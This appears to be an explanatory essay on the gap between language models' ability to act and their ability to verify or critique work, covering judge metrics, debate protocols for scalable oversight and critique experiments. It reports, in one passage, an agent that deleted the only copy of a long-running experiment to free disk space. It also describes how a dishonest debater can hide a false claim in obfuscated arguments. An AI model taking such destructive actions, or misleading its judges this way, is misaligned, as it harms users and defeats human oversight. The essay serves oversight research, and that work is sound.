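# The gap between a language model's ability to act and its ability to critique others' actions

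## Doing a task, judging it and saying what is wrong with it

A language model can produce work, and it can also judge work done by itself, another model or a person. It may be better at one than the other. For example, a model may write good programs but also approve bad ones, or it may recognise a wrong answer to a question it could not have answered itself. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap now matters in practice because software teams use language models to check what other language models produce, including the work of agents. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the results.

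Given a bug report for Django, a Python web framework, one model can write a patch, a set of code changes meant to fix the bug. Another model can read the report and the patch and judge whether the patch works. It can also identify the bug that remains, for instance that the new code crashes when a list is empty. If an agent wrote the patch over forty steps, a reviewer can search the record for the step where it went wrong. For example, the agent may have misread an error message at step 12 and spent the rest of its time repairing a file that had no errors.

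Generation is producing an answer or carrying out a task. Verification, which some papers call discrimination, is deciding whether an answer or action is right, without having to say why. Critique is stating in words a specific flaw in an answer or action. Fault location is finding the step at which a run went wrong. A run is the full record of an agent's thoughts, actions and observations on one task. The judge is the model or person who gives the final verdict. A critic is a model that supplies critiques to the judge or to whoever did the task.

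In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer, verify and critique as separate tasks, and compared how well one model did each. In one of their examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom. Verifying the summary means only answering "yes" when asked whether it has a flaw, while critiquing it means pointing out that the kingdom is in a video game.

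The first difficulty in locating a fault is deciding what counts as one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a step as an error only if it meets three conditions. The agent must commit to something, not just read a file. The step must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, not in hindsight. It must also lead the work away from any path to a solution, though a later step may lead it back. The earliest such step is the run's first mistake. Two people who marked runs independently agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and almost as well on which step was the first mistake (0.73).

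In practice, a model can judge work correctly and still fail to say what is wrong with it, or the reverse. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 Django patches written by coding agents, with each model run at three effort settings. They labelled 55 of the patches wrong, mainly on the basis of tests stricter than the benchmark's own. The models rejected a wrong patch in 205 reviews. In 146 of those, they named the defect that the stricter test checks for, and in the other 59 they named only part of it or pointed to something else. They accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews, and in 111 of those they described the defect but passed the patch anyway.

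Some of those 111 acceptances may be defensible, because the bug reports for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not have asked for the behaviour that the strict test checks. Language models also sorted the reviews, and no person validated the sorting. Still, the written critiques were often better than the verdicts. This is a useful corrective to the usual worry about the discriminator-critic gap, which is how far a model's verification exceeds what its written critiques convey.

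### Who judges whom

The claim that "models verify better than they generate" conflates three cases: a model judging its own output, a model judging the output of a peer of about the same ability, and a weaker model or a person judging the output of a stronger system. Evidence about one case is weak evidence about the others.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give a good reason to treat self-judgment and peer judgment separately. They had 37 models on nine benchmarks check their own answers, answers from their own model family and answers from other families. Better problem-solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept one from another family. Checking also helped less when the solver and checker gave more similar answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in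 LLM Harnesses* (2026) likewise describes how a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors that its own generator tends to make.

A judge about as capable as the model it is judging can do the task itself and compare answers, but a weaker judge mostly can't. In one pairing from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Flash could not have found the answers to most of the puzzles Pro solved, so to judge them well it needs a method other than solving them. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided.

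Training, evaluation and monitoring all depend on this last arrangement once a system becomes more capable than the people and models that check it. In much of today's training, a model receives a reward when a judge approves its answer. Elasky and colleagues point out that wrongly accepting an answer then does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. In evaluation, developers often use a fixed judge to compare a new agent with its predecessor, and the comparison becomes unreliable if the new agent's failures are more convincing than the old one's. Monitoring needs a judge that examines the agent's actions as well as the result. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored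 the run as solved even though that directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### Why raw scores mislead

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at verifying outputs than at producing them, under a stated measure. It can be negative, and it depends heavily on the measure. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, contrast the questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" A model that guesses will almost never get the open question right, but will get the yes-or-no question right about half the time. Scores of 60% on open questions and 70% on yes-or-no questions therefore don't show that a model verifies better than it generates. The measured gap also depends on which wrong answers the model is asked to reject, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

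A judge's accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks. A judge that accepts every run without reading it is right 80 times. A second judge reads the runs, accepts 80% of the correct ones and has a wrongful acceptance rate of 40%, meaning that it accepts 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 64 of the 80 correct runs and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 76 correct verdicts and a lower accuracy than the judge that reads nothing.

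Real reviewers can be less accurate than a policy of accepting every patch. Among Django patches that pass the benchmark's own tests, Shen and colleagues count 16.7% that fail stricter tests, so accepting them all would be 83.3% accurate. With that share of bad patches, the error rates they measured imply an accuracy of about 73% for Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort and about 88% for Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort. Haiku's verdicts did carry some information about which patches were wrong, but they would still be about ten points less accurate than accepting every patch.

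Balanced accuracy is the simplest remedy. It averages the share of right outputs that the judge accepts and the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The judge that reads the outputs gets (80% + 60%) / 2 = 70%. The judge that accepts everything gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, as does any judge that always gives the same verdict.

Macro-F1 is the other common remedy. It is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict, where F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the misses and the false calls. For "right", the judge that reads has 64 hits, 16 misses and 8 false calls, so its F1 is 128/152, or 0.84. For "wrong", it has 12 hits, 8 misses and 16 false calls, so its F1 is 24/48, or 0.50. Its macro-F1 is 0.67. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.89 for "right" and zero for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

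The table applies these measures to the same two judges as the agent's success rate changes.

| Runs that are right | Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | accepts everything | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 50% | reads the runs | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 80% | accepts everything | 80% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 80% | reads the runs | 76% | 70% | 0.67 |
| 95% | accepts everything | 95% | 50% | 0.49 |
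| 95% | reads the runs | 79% | 70% | 0.55 |

Macro-F1 puts the judges in the sensible order every time, but an unchanged judge's score falls from 0.70 to 0.55 as the agent improves. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to macro-F1 for this reason in *Balanced Accuracy*. In their 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked a set of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy.

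A judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the real difference in success rate between models. If a judge accepts right outputs at rate t and wrong outputs at rate f, and a model's true success rate is x, the judge accepts a fraction tx + f(1 − x) of the model's outputs. When x rises, this fraction rises by only (t − f) times as much. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, a real improvement of ten points shows up as four. The factor t − f equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports scores on this scale, with 0 for a constant verdict and 100 for perfect agreement.

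Macro-F1 is still used, and Elasky and colleagues reasonably chose it because the share of right answers varied between their settings and plain accuracy would have favoured judges that default to one verdict. However, macro-F1 figures can't be compared across studies with different base rates. Balanced accuracy also has a weakness, because it gives the two kinds of error equal weight. Shen and colleagues note that for a code review gate, accepting a wrong patch usually does more harm than rejecting a right one, and in a large audit where failures are rare, even a low false alarm rate (the share of sound runs that the judge flags) can make the real failures hard to find among the flagged runs.

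### Choosing the better of two answers

Balanced accuracy lets researchers compare judges with each other, but not judging with doing. For the second comparison, they measure both by the accuracy of the final answer. They draw several answers from the generator, let the judge choose one, and compare the accuracy of the chosen answers with that of a single answer drawn without selection. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive generation-verification gap this way. Saunders and colleagues had the judge choose between two answers, and they give two reasons for preferring this method to verification accuracy. The judge does not have to be calibrated to each generator's base rate, and because both answers address the same question, it gets no credit for merely noticing which questions are hard.

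A few lines of algebra give the size of the gain. Suppose that the generator is right with probability p, independently on each try, that the judge errs independently on each answer at the rates t and f, and that a coin toss settles ties.

- With probability p², both answers are right, and so is the choice.
- With probability (1 − p)², both are wrong, and no judge can help.
- With probability 2p(1 − p), one is right and one is wrong, and the judge's verdicts matter.

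In the mixed case, the judge picks the right answer outright if it accepts that one and rejects the other, which has probability t(1 − f). If it accepts both or rejects both, the coin gives it the right answer half the time, which adds ½[tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)]. The sum simplifies to (1 + t − f)/2. This is exactly the judge's balanced accuracy, which gives that measure a concrete meaning: it is the chance of picking the right answer from a mixed pair. The final accuracy is therefore

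p² + 2p(1 − p) × (1 + t − f)/2 = p + p(1 − p)(t − f).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for any number of candidates and any set of ordered scores. It reduces to this one when there are two candidates and the verdicts are accept or reject.

Suppose p = 0.6, t = 0.8 and f = 0.4. The gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, so accuracy rises from 60% to 69.6%. A perfect judge would raise it to 84%, the chance that at least one of the two answers is right. The values of t and f used here are plausible. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had models judge patches from 35 coding agents, and GPT-6 Sol's median rates were 40.0% for wrongful acceptance (f = 0.4) and 22.2% for wrongful rejection (t ≈ 0.78).

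If t equals f, the gain is zero, however high both are. For example, selection gains nothing from a judge that accepts 95% of right answers if it also accepts 95% of wrong ones. If t is below f, selection does harm. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) proves an equivalent condition, that a verifier improves on a random pick only if its accuracy on good outputs and its accuracy on bad outputs sum to more than one.

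The gain also approaches zero as p nears 1, because mixed pairs become rare. The same judge that adds 9.6 points at p = 0.6 adds only 1.9 at p = 0.95. A smaller gap in a stronger model may therefore mean only that there are fewer errors left to fix. Dividing the gain by p(1 − p) shows whether the judge itself has changed.

The figure also depends on the selection rule. Lu and colleagues use "verifier gain", the improvement from drawing answers until the judge accepts one. With the same p, t and f, 75% of accepted answers are right, so the gain is 15 points instead of 9.6. Neither number is the true gap, because each measures the same judge under a different selection rule.

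The assumption of independence overstates how much a judge can add, because real tasks differ in difficulty. A generator that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has an average p of 0.6, but it never gives one right and one wrong answer to the same task, so even a perfect judge adds nothing. In a less extreme case from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would yield at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

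A judge's f also depends on the agent being judged. Across the 35 agents in Li's study, GPT-6 Sol's wrongful acceptance rate ranged from 2% to 69%, and on the same tasks it tended to be higher for more capable agents. A developer who measures f on last year's agent and uses that value in the formula for this year's agent will probably expect too much of the judge.

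## When theory says checking is easier than doing

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a judge would be good at judging work it could not do itself. The usual explanation comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The standard example is 3-SAT.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that are each either true or false. Each clause mentions three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the clause specifies, for instance "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A solution assigns true or false to every variable so that all the clauses hold. With 100 variables and 430 clauses, checking an assignment takes one pass through the list and at most 1,290 lookups. Finding a solution by brute force may mean trying all 2^100 assignments, about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a computer that tries a billion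 a second some 40 trillion years.

The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve quickly, where "quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check quickly, so 3-SAT is in NP. If P and NP were the same, an algorithm could also find a satisfying assignment quickly, and the claim that checking is easier than doing would lose its best example.

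Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists also believe P ≠ NP. It quotes another theorist, Scott Aaronson, who, unlike Fortnow, now feels "in my bones" that a proof is not far off.

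On 23 November, two days before Aaronson wrote that, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to his *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about computations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP, because circuits limited to algebra could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so a task that is too hard for them may still be feasible for an ordinary computer.

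The figure 2ⁿ describes the time brute force takes, and nobody has shown that it is the minimum. Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI announced another refutation in the same week. These results have no practical effect on the example above. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

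A proof that P ≠ NP would mean that every quick algorithm fails on some instances, but those may not be the instances anyone cares about. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work fine in practice. In that case, there would be little gap between doing and checking to exploit. The theory also concerns exact checks. A short program checks every clause, but a language model reading 430 of them might skip one. P ≠ NP would therefore put no limits on t and f, the rates at which a particular model accepts right and wrong answers.

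### When checking means redoing the work, or predicting the future

Checking a sum is about as much work as doing it. If someone gives 943 as the answer to 347 + 586, you would normally check it by adding the columns again (the answer is 933), and subtracting 586 from 943 takes just as long. A model that adds badly will therefore check sums badly too, unless it makes different mistakes the second time.

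Some problems in P are still much easier to check than to solve, and for these the gap doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. One example is matrix multiplication, which can be checked with Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the resulting column, and compares the answer with C times r. That takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes 20 independent checks less than once in a million.

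Open-ended plans are harder to check than arithmetic. Suppose an agent plans to move a company's customer records to a new database over a weekend. A reviewer can confirm that each command is valid and still not know whether the plan is good, because that depends on which other systems read the old database and what the staff will do on Monday. Redoing the work doesn't help, since a second plan would raise the same questions. The reviewer has to predict the consequences, and may be no better at that than the planner was.

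### One flaw is enough to reject

If the answer to that sum had been 944, the last digits (7 + 6 = 13) would have been enough to reject it. The last digit of 943 is right, but that doesn't prove the whole answer is. Calling a piece of work good is usually a claim about all its parts, or about every situation in which it will be used. "This patch works" means that the patch does the right thing on every input the bug report covers. A crash on one of those inputs refutes the claim, and anyone can confirm the crash by running the code, but the patch could work on a thousand inputs and the claim would still be unproved.

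A satisfying assignment for 3-SAT is an exception, because the list of clauses is short enough to check completely. The claim that no assignment satisfies the clauses is more typical. A single satisfying assignment would refute it, but nobody knows a kind of proof for it that is always short.

A flaw counts only if it is valid and matters for the task. For example, a crash on an empty list is no reason to reject a patch if the task never involved empty lists. This may partly explain why the code reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested could describe a defect and still approve the patch.

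In mathematics, people can certify an answer by writing the proof in a language that a program such as Lean checks line by line. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP is written this way, so a reader who can't follow the argument can still rely on it. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean statement was a correct version of the result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. Most work that agents do has no formal statement.

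Without a formal proof, a judge can only accumulate evidence that a claim is true. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure for a person questioning a language model, in which one failed check rejects the claim, while acceptance requires enough passed checks to reach a threshold fixed in advance. If the person runs out of rounds first, the claim fails by default. In the paper's example, an organiser tests whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements. If a conflict exists, each check has a known minimum chance of exposing it, whatever the model replies.

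Spot checks are much better at detecting widespread errors than a single fatal one. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements and violates ten of them. An organiser who checks 25 requirements at random has less than a 5% chance of missing every violation. If the schedule violates only one, the organiser has to check 96 to get the same assurance.

More checks also give a good schedule more chances to be wrongly rejected. If a person mistakenly reports a violation in 2% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 25 checks only about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off and show that in some cases no number of checks meets the targets for both kinds of error.

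This suggests that critics are most useful when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. That can be true even of sums, since a judge who is told that the answer 943 is wrong in the tens column has only one column to check. It is less true of plans, because a criticism such as "The billing system will break on Monday" is itself a prediction, and the judge may have no way to confirm it.

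The same reasoning implies that critics should mainly reduce wrongful acceptances. Suppose a critic can only turn a judge's acceptances into rejections. It overturns a share c of the wrongful acceptances by pointing to real flaws, and a share s of the rightful ones by raising spurious flaws that the judge believes. The wrongful acceptance rate f falls to f(1 − c) and the rightful acceptance rate t falls to t(1 − s), so t − f changes by fc − ts, and the critic helps only if fc is greater than ts.

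For a critic to help the judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, c must be more than twice s. With c = 0.5 and s = 0.1, t − f rises from 0.40 to 0.52, and the gain from choosing between two answers rises in proportion. With a stricter judge that has f = 0.05, c would have to be more than 16 times s. Critics should therefore help most when an agent's failures are convincing and the judge accepts many of them, but they can easily do harm when the judge already accepts very few.

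When a critic finds no flaw in an answer, that is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it seems. Suppose that 80% of answers are right, and that a critic finds a real flaw in 70% of the wrong ones and never reports a false one. If it finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 93%. To raise that chance to 99%, the critic would have to catch about 96% of wrong answers. A developer can estimate the share it catches only from flaws that somebody has already found by other means.

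### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

The argument from 3-SAT covers one kind of gap. Davidson and colleagues distinguish at least three, which differ in what the model verifies, how cleanly researchers can measure the outcome, and how easily they can trace the ability to particular training data.

The computational gap arises when finding a solution takes a search and checking it doesn't. Davidson and colleagues trace it to P versus NP and write that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. That claim is too strong, because P versus NP is still an open question. Researchers can measure this gap cleanly because a solution either satisfies the conditions or doesn't, but they can't easily tell which training examples taught a model to reason this way.

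For factual questions, the gap is between recalling a fact and recognising it. People often fail to remember a name that they would pick out of a list at once. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the structure of language models probably widens the gap, because a verdict is a choice between a couple of tokens (the units of text that a model produces), while an answer is a sequence drawn from the whole vocabulary and can go wrong at each step. Answering a factual question involves no search, and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" contains no evidence that it is true, so a model that has never learned the fact can't work it out by reading more carefully. The training data matters much more directly here, and Davidson and colleagues vary it in their experiments using invented facts.

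The aesthetic gap is the one most people know from experience. Someone can admire the Sistine Chapel without being able to paint it or say what makes it great. Similarly, a language model can prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to match it. But aesthetic quality has no objective measure, so a researcher must decide whose taste defines a wrong acceptance before calculating a wrongful acceptance rate.

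Because the causes differ, a result about one class is weak evidence about another. More thinking time lets a judge check more clauses, but it can't supply a fact the judge never learned. The difference is especially large when a weak judge checks a strong system. A simple program can check a 3-SAT solution from a solver of any strength, but to check a fact, a judge has to know it already or look it up, and weaker models will generally know fewer obscure facts. Code review mixes all three classes: whether a loop ever ends is computational, whether a Django function accepts an empty value is factual, and whether the code is readable is partly a matter of taste. A single score for a model's code review averages over these classes, so it may not hold for a project with a different mix.

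### Debate, and arguments that nobody can refute

A critic needs a flaw that fits into one checkable statement. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for cases where the judge couldn't confirm the flaw from one statement. In the basic version, which the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* also describes, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge chooses between them. Training rewards the system that convinces the judge.

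Debate could let a judge settle a question that is too large to check alone. For example, two debaters disagree about the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries, and the judge has time to read only one. Each debater states a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that each debater's subtotals add up to that debater's total. Since the totals differ, the subtotals must differ for at least one half. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single entry, which the judge looks up. An honest debater always wins, even though the judge has only done ten rounds of easy addition and read one entry.

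Irving, Christiano and Amodei drew an analogy with complexity classes. A judge who can only do quick computations can settle only problems in P. With one untrusted adviser who hands over solutions to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. With two advisers who argue opposite sides and play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

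This is because a debate has the structure of a game. A position is winning if the player has a move such that, for every reply, they have a further move, and so on until they win. With n yes-or-no moves there are 2ⁿ possible games, too many for a judge to examine when n is large. But if both sides play perfectly, each chooses the moves that are worst for the other, and the judge only has to check how the one game they play ends.

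Perfect play is a large assumption. In the ledger example, an honest debater can add up any half on request, but in other cases a debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into a great many plausible steps, at least one of them wrong, and neither side can find the error.

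Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factors. Her opponent, Bob, runs a standard test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of the 1,000 assertions is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take so long that much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of doing so. If only one range contains a factor, Bob's guess at the false assertion will be right one time in 1,000. The judge could run the test too, so this example only illustrates the problem. When there is no such test, the judge sees a long argument that the opponent says is wrong but can't find an error in. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the opponent were lying.

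In the terms used earlier, Bob can verify but can't critique. Debate thus depends on the debaters having a small discriminator-critic gap, which is far from guaranteed in the hard cases that debate is meant for. It is still unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Irving writes that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect it.

The 2018 analogy allows an honest debater unlimited computation. In one reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras present protocols in which an honest debater needs only about as much computation as the task itself takes, even against an opponent with vastly more. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the task is a computation that occasionally requires a human judgment, and the protocol needs only a few of those judgments to catch a false claim.

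This works much as the ledger does. An honest debater who can carry out the whole computation knows what every intermediate result should be, so they can find the first wrong one. But the protocol assumes that someone can write the task down as explicit steps, which rules out answers that a model reaches by something more like intuition. It also treats the human judgments as the definition of what is correct, so it cannot catch errors in those judgments.

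*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, drops the requirement that anyone find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. In the prime number example, Bob can give a probability of 99.9% to each of the 1,000 claims that a range contains no factor. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 claims hold would be only about 37%, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion. To win, she would need to show that one of Bob's probabilities is badly off, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

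Bob could use the same arithmetic against an honest Alice. If her argument depends on 1,000 steps all being true, he can lower the probability of each by 0.1% and leave her conclusion in doubt, though no single figure is wrong enough to be worth disputing. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the answer. An argument that rests on many independent pieces of evidence, most of which point the same way, is stable, but a good deal of mathematics and programming relies on long chains in which every step must hold, and these are unstable.

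Irving lists another requirement, A-provability, which means that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. He explains that it is needed because a mathematical trick can make stability easy to get, by rewriting a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence, but this is no use if Alice can't answer the rewritten claims. So the protocol relieves the honest critic of having to locate the flaw but requires more of the honest prover. That seems a reasonable trade, although it leaves out true conclusions for which the prover has no stable argument.

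### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving has said that debate would not be enough by itself. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), including Irving, combine it with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and exploration guarantees, which are assurances that training will find the good arguments. They write that this combination would solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training objective that rewards what its developers want.

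Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. He and Irving, now chief scientist of Resolution, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expects superalignment, which means aligning systems far more capable than people, to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

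Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that people can't tell by inspecting an AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because the output passes through a large and poorly understood world before it has its effects. This seems right for open-ended plans, and the reviewer of the database move faces the same difficulty. It is less persuasive as an argument against oversight in general. The judge of the ledger couldn't have added up 1,024 entries either, but got the right total by making two debaters narrow their disagreement. People who can't inspect a plan unaided may still be able to judge it with help from systems that have opposing incentives.

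Whether that help is enough depends on what the debaters end up disagreeing about. If it is whether a billing script reads the old database, the judge can open the script. If it is how a rival company or a government will react, the judge has only another prediction, and further rounds may just produce narrower predictions. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by assuming that the human's judgment is correct, which Yudkowsky's argument questions. Irving and his co-authors, by contrast, acknowledge that good human input still has to be secured.

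Complexity theory also can't settle Yudkowsky's claim about institutions, because a company might skip a sound protocol to save time or money. On the narrower question of checking, nobody has shown that the conditions of Irving's theorems hold for consequential plans. Yudkowsky has a good reason to doubt that they do, but no proof that they fail. Irving wants more debate experiments with human participants, and datasets built to provoke obfuscated arguments.

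## Experiments that compare generation, verification and critique in one model

Debate in its basic form depends on a small discriminator-critic gap. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI measured that gap in language models. Their models were built like GPT-3 and were much weaker than today's, so the sizes of the gaps they found are now mostly of historical interest. But later studies still struggle with the measurement problems that Saunders and colleagues ran into.

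Each of five models learned from human-written examples to answer, verify, critique, judge whether a critique was valid, and revise an answer. The answers were mainly summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Because one network did every task, the critic was never less capable than the verifier, so if it missed a flaw that it could detect when verifying, it probably had difficulty putting the flaw into words.

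All three scores measure the quality of an answer:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- For D, the model writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to have a flaw, and keeps the one with the lower estimate.
- For C, it writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

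D minus G is the generation-verification gap, and D minus C is the discriminator-critic gap. People often miss flaws in summaries, so the researchers added four synthetic tasks where a program can check both answers and critiques.

| Task | What counts as a valid critique | Discriminator-critic gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one aspect of a passage | Any flaw that a person confirms | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
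| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Put words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| Answer reading-comprehension questions (RACE) | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

D and C were both higher than G, except where a model could not do the task at all. So both verdicts and critiques were good enough to improve a model's own answers. The discriminator-critic gap did not clearly narrow as models got larger. It stayed about constant in summarization, may have shrunk in most of the synthetic tasks, and widened in RACE.

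The negative gaps seem strange, since a model can hardly explain more flaws than it notices. Saunders and colleagues suspect that they come from the way C works. The program discards every invalid critique, and a right answer has no valid ones, so C never rejects a right answer (t = 1 in the earlier notation). If the critic identifies a real flaw in a share h of the wrong answers, then f = 1 − h and t − f = h.

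By comparison, a discriminator that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has t − f = 0.4. A critic that finds the flaw in only half of the wrong answers scores higher, with t − f = 0.5, even though the discriminator rejects 60% of wrong answers. The critic only has to identify where a flaw would be, not whether there is one. In the paper's RACE example, the answer covers two questions with four options each, which leaves six possible critiques, so even random guesses would sometimes be right.

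Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this "search" against the human's verdicts, but call it a real advantage of having a person in the loop. Both points seem right. The negative gaps are good evidence that a critic can help a judge who reliably recognises valid critiques, but poor evidence that the model can state everything it knows.

The positive gap in summarization is also ambiguous. The model may have detected flaws it couldn't articulate, or the discriminator may have recognised the writing style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor and rejected an answer without detecting any particular flaw. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one raised C, but not to the level of D.

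### Whether critiques help people find flaws

The same researchers gave labellers a passage and a summary and asked them to write down as many flaws as they could find. Labellers who also saw eight critiques written by the model found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

People who see more criticisms may simply believe more bad ones. To test this, the researchers had people write some of the summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it, each with a standard error of five points. The writers of those summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. So the model's help did not make labellers much less discriminating, but it did lead them to write more invalid critiques, because they wrote more critiques overall.

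This is good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but weaker evidence that they lead to better verdicts. With assistance, labellers found something to criticise in 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There was no independent record of which summaries were sound, so the trial can't show how many of the extra criticisms were deserved, and that determines whether a critic improves a judge's t − f. People could also do the task unaided in about ten minutes, so the result may not carry over to work they can't check.

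Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though their answers were harder to fault. Unlike the smallest models, they could also use the critiques to improve those answers. But revising with critiques was not clearly better than having the model revise an answer several times without a critique and keep the version it rated best.

### Filtering a model's own answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers, without using critiques. A verifier rates each answer, and a rule keeps some of them, such as those rated at least 8 out of 10. The gap is the average score of the kept answers minus the average score of all the answers. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. If the score on a question rises from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10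 points and the relative gap is 25%.

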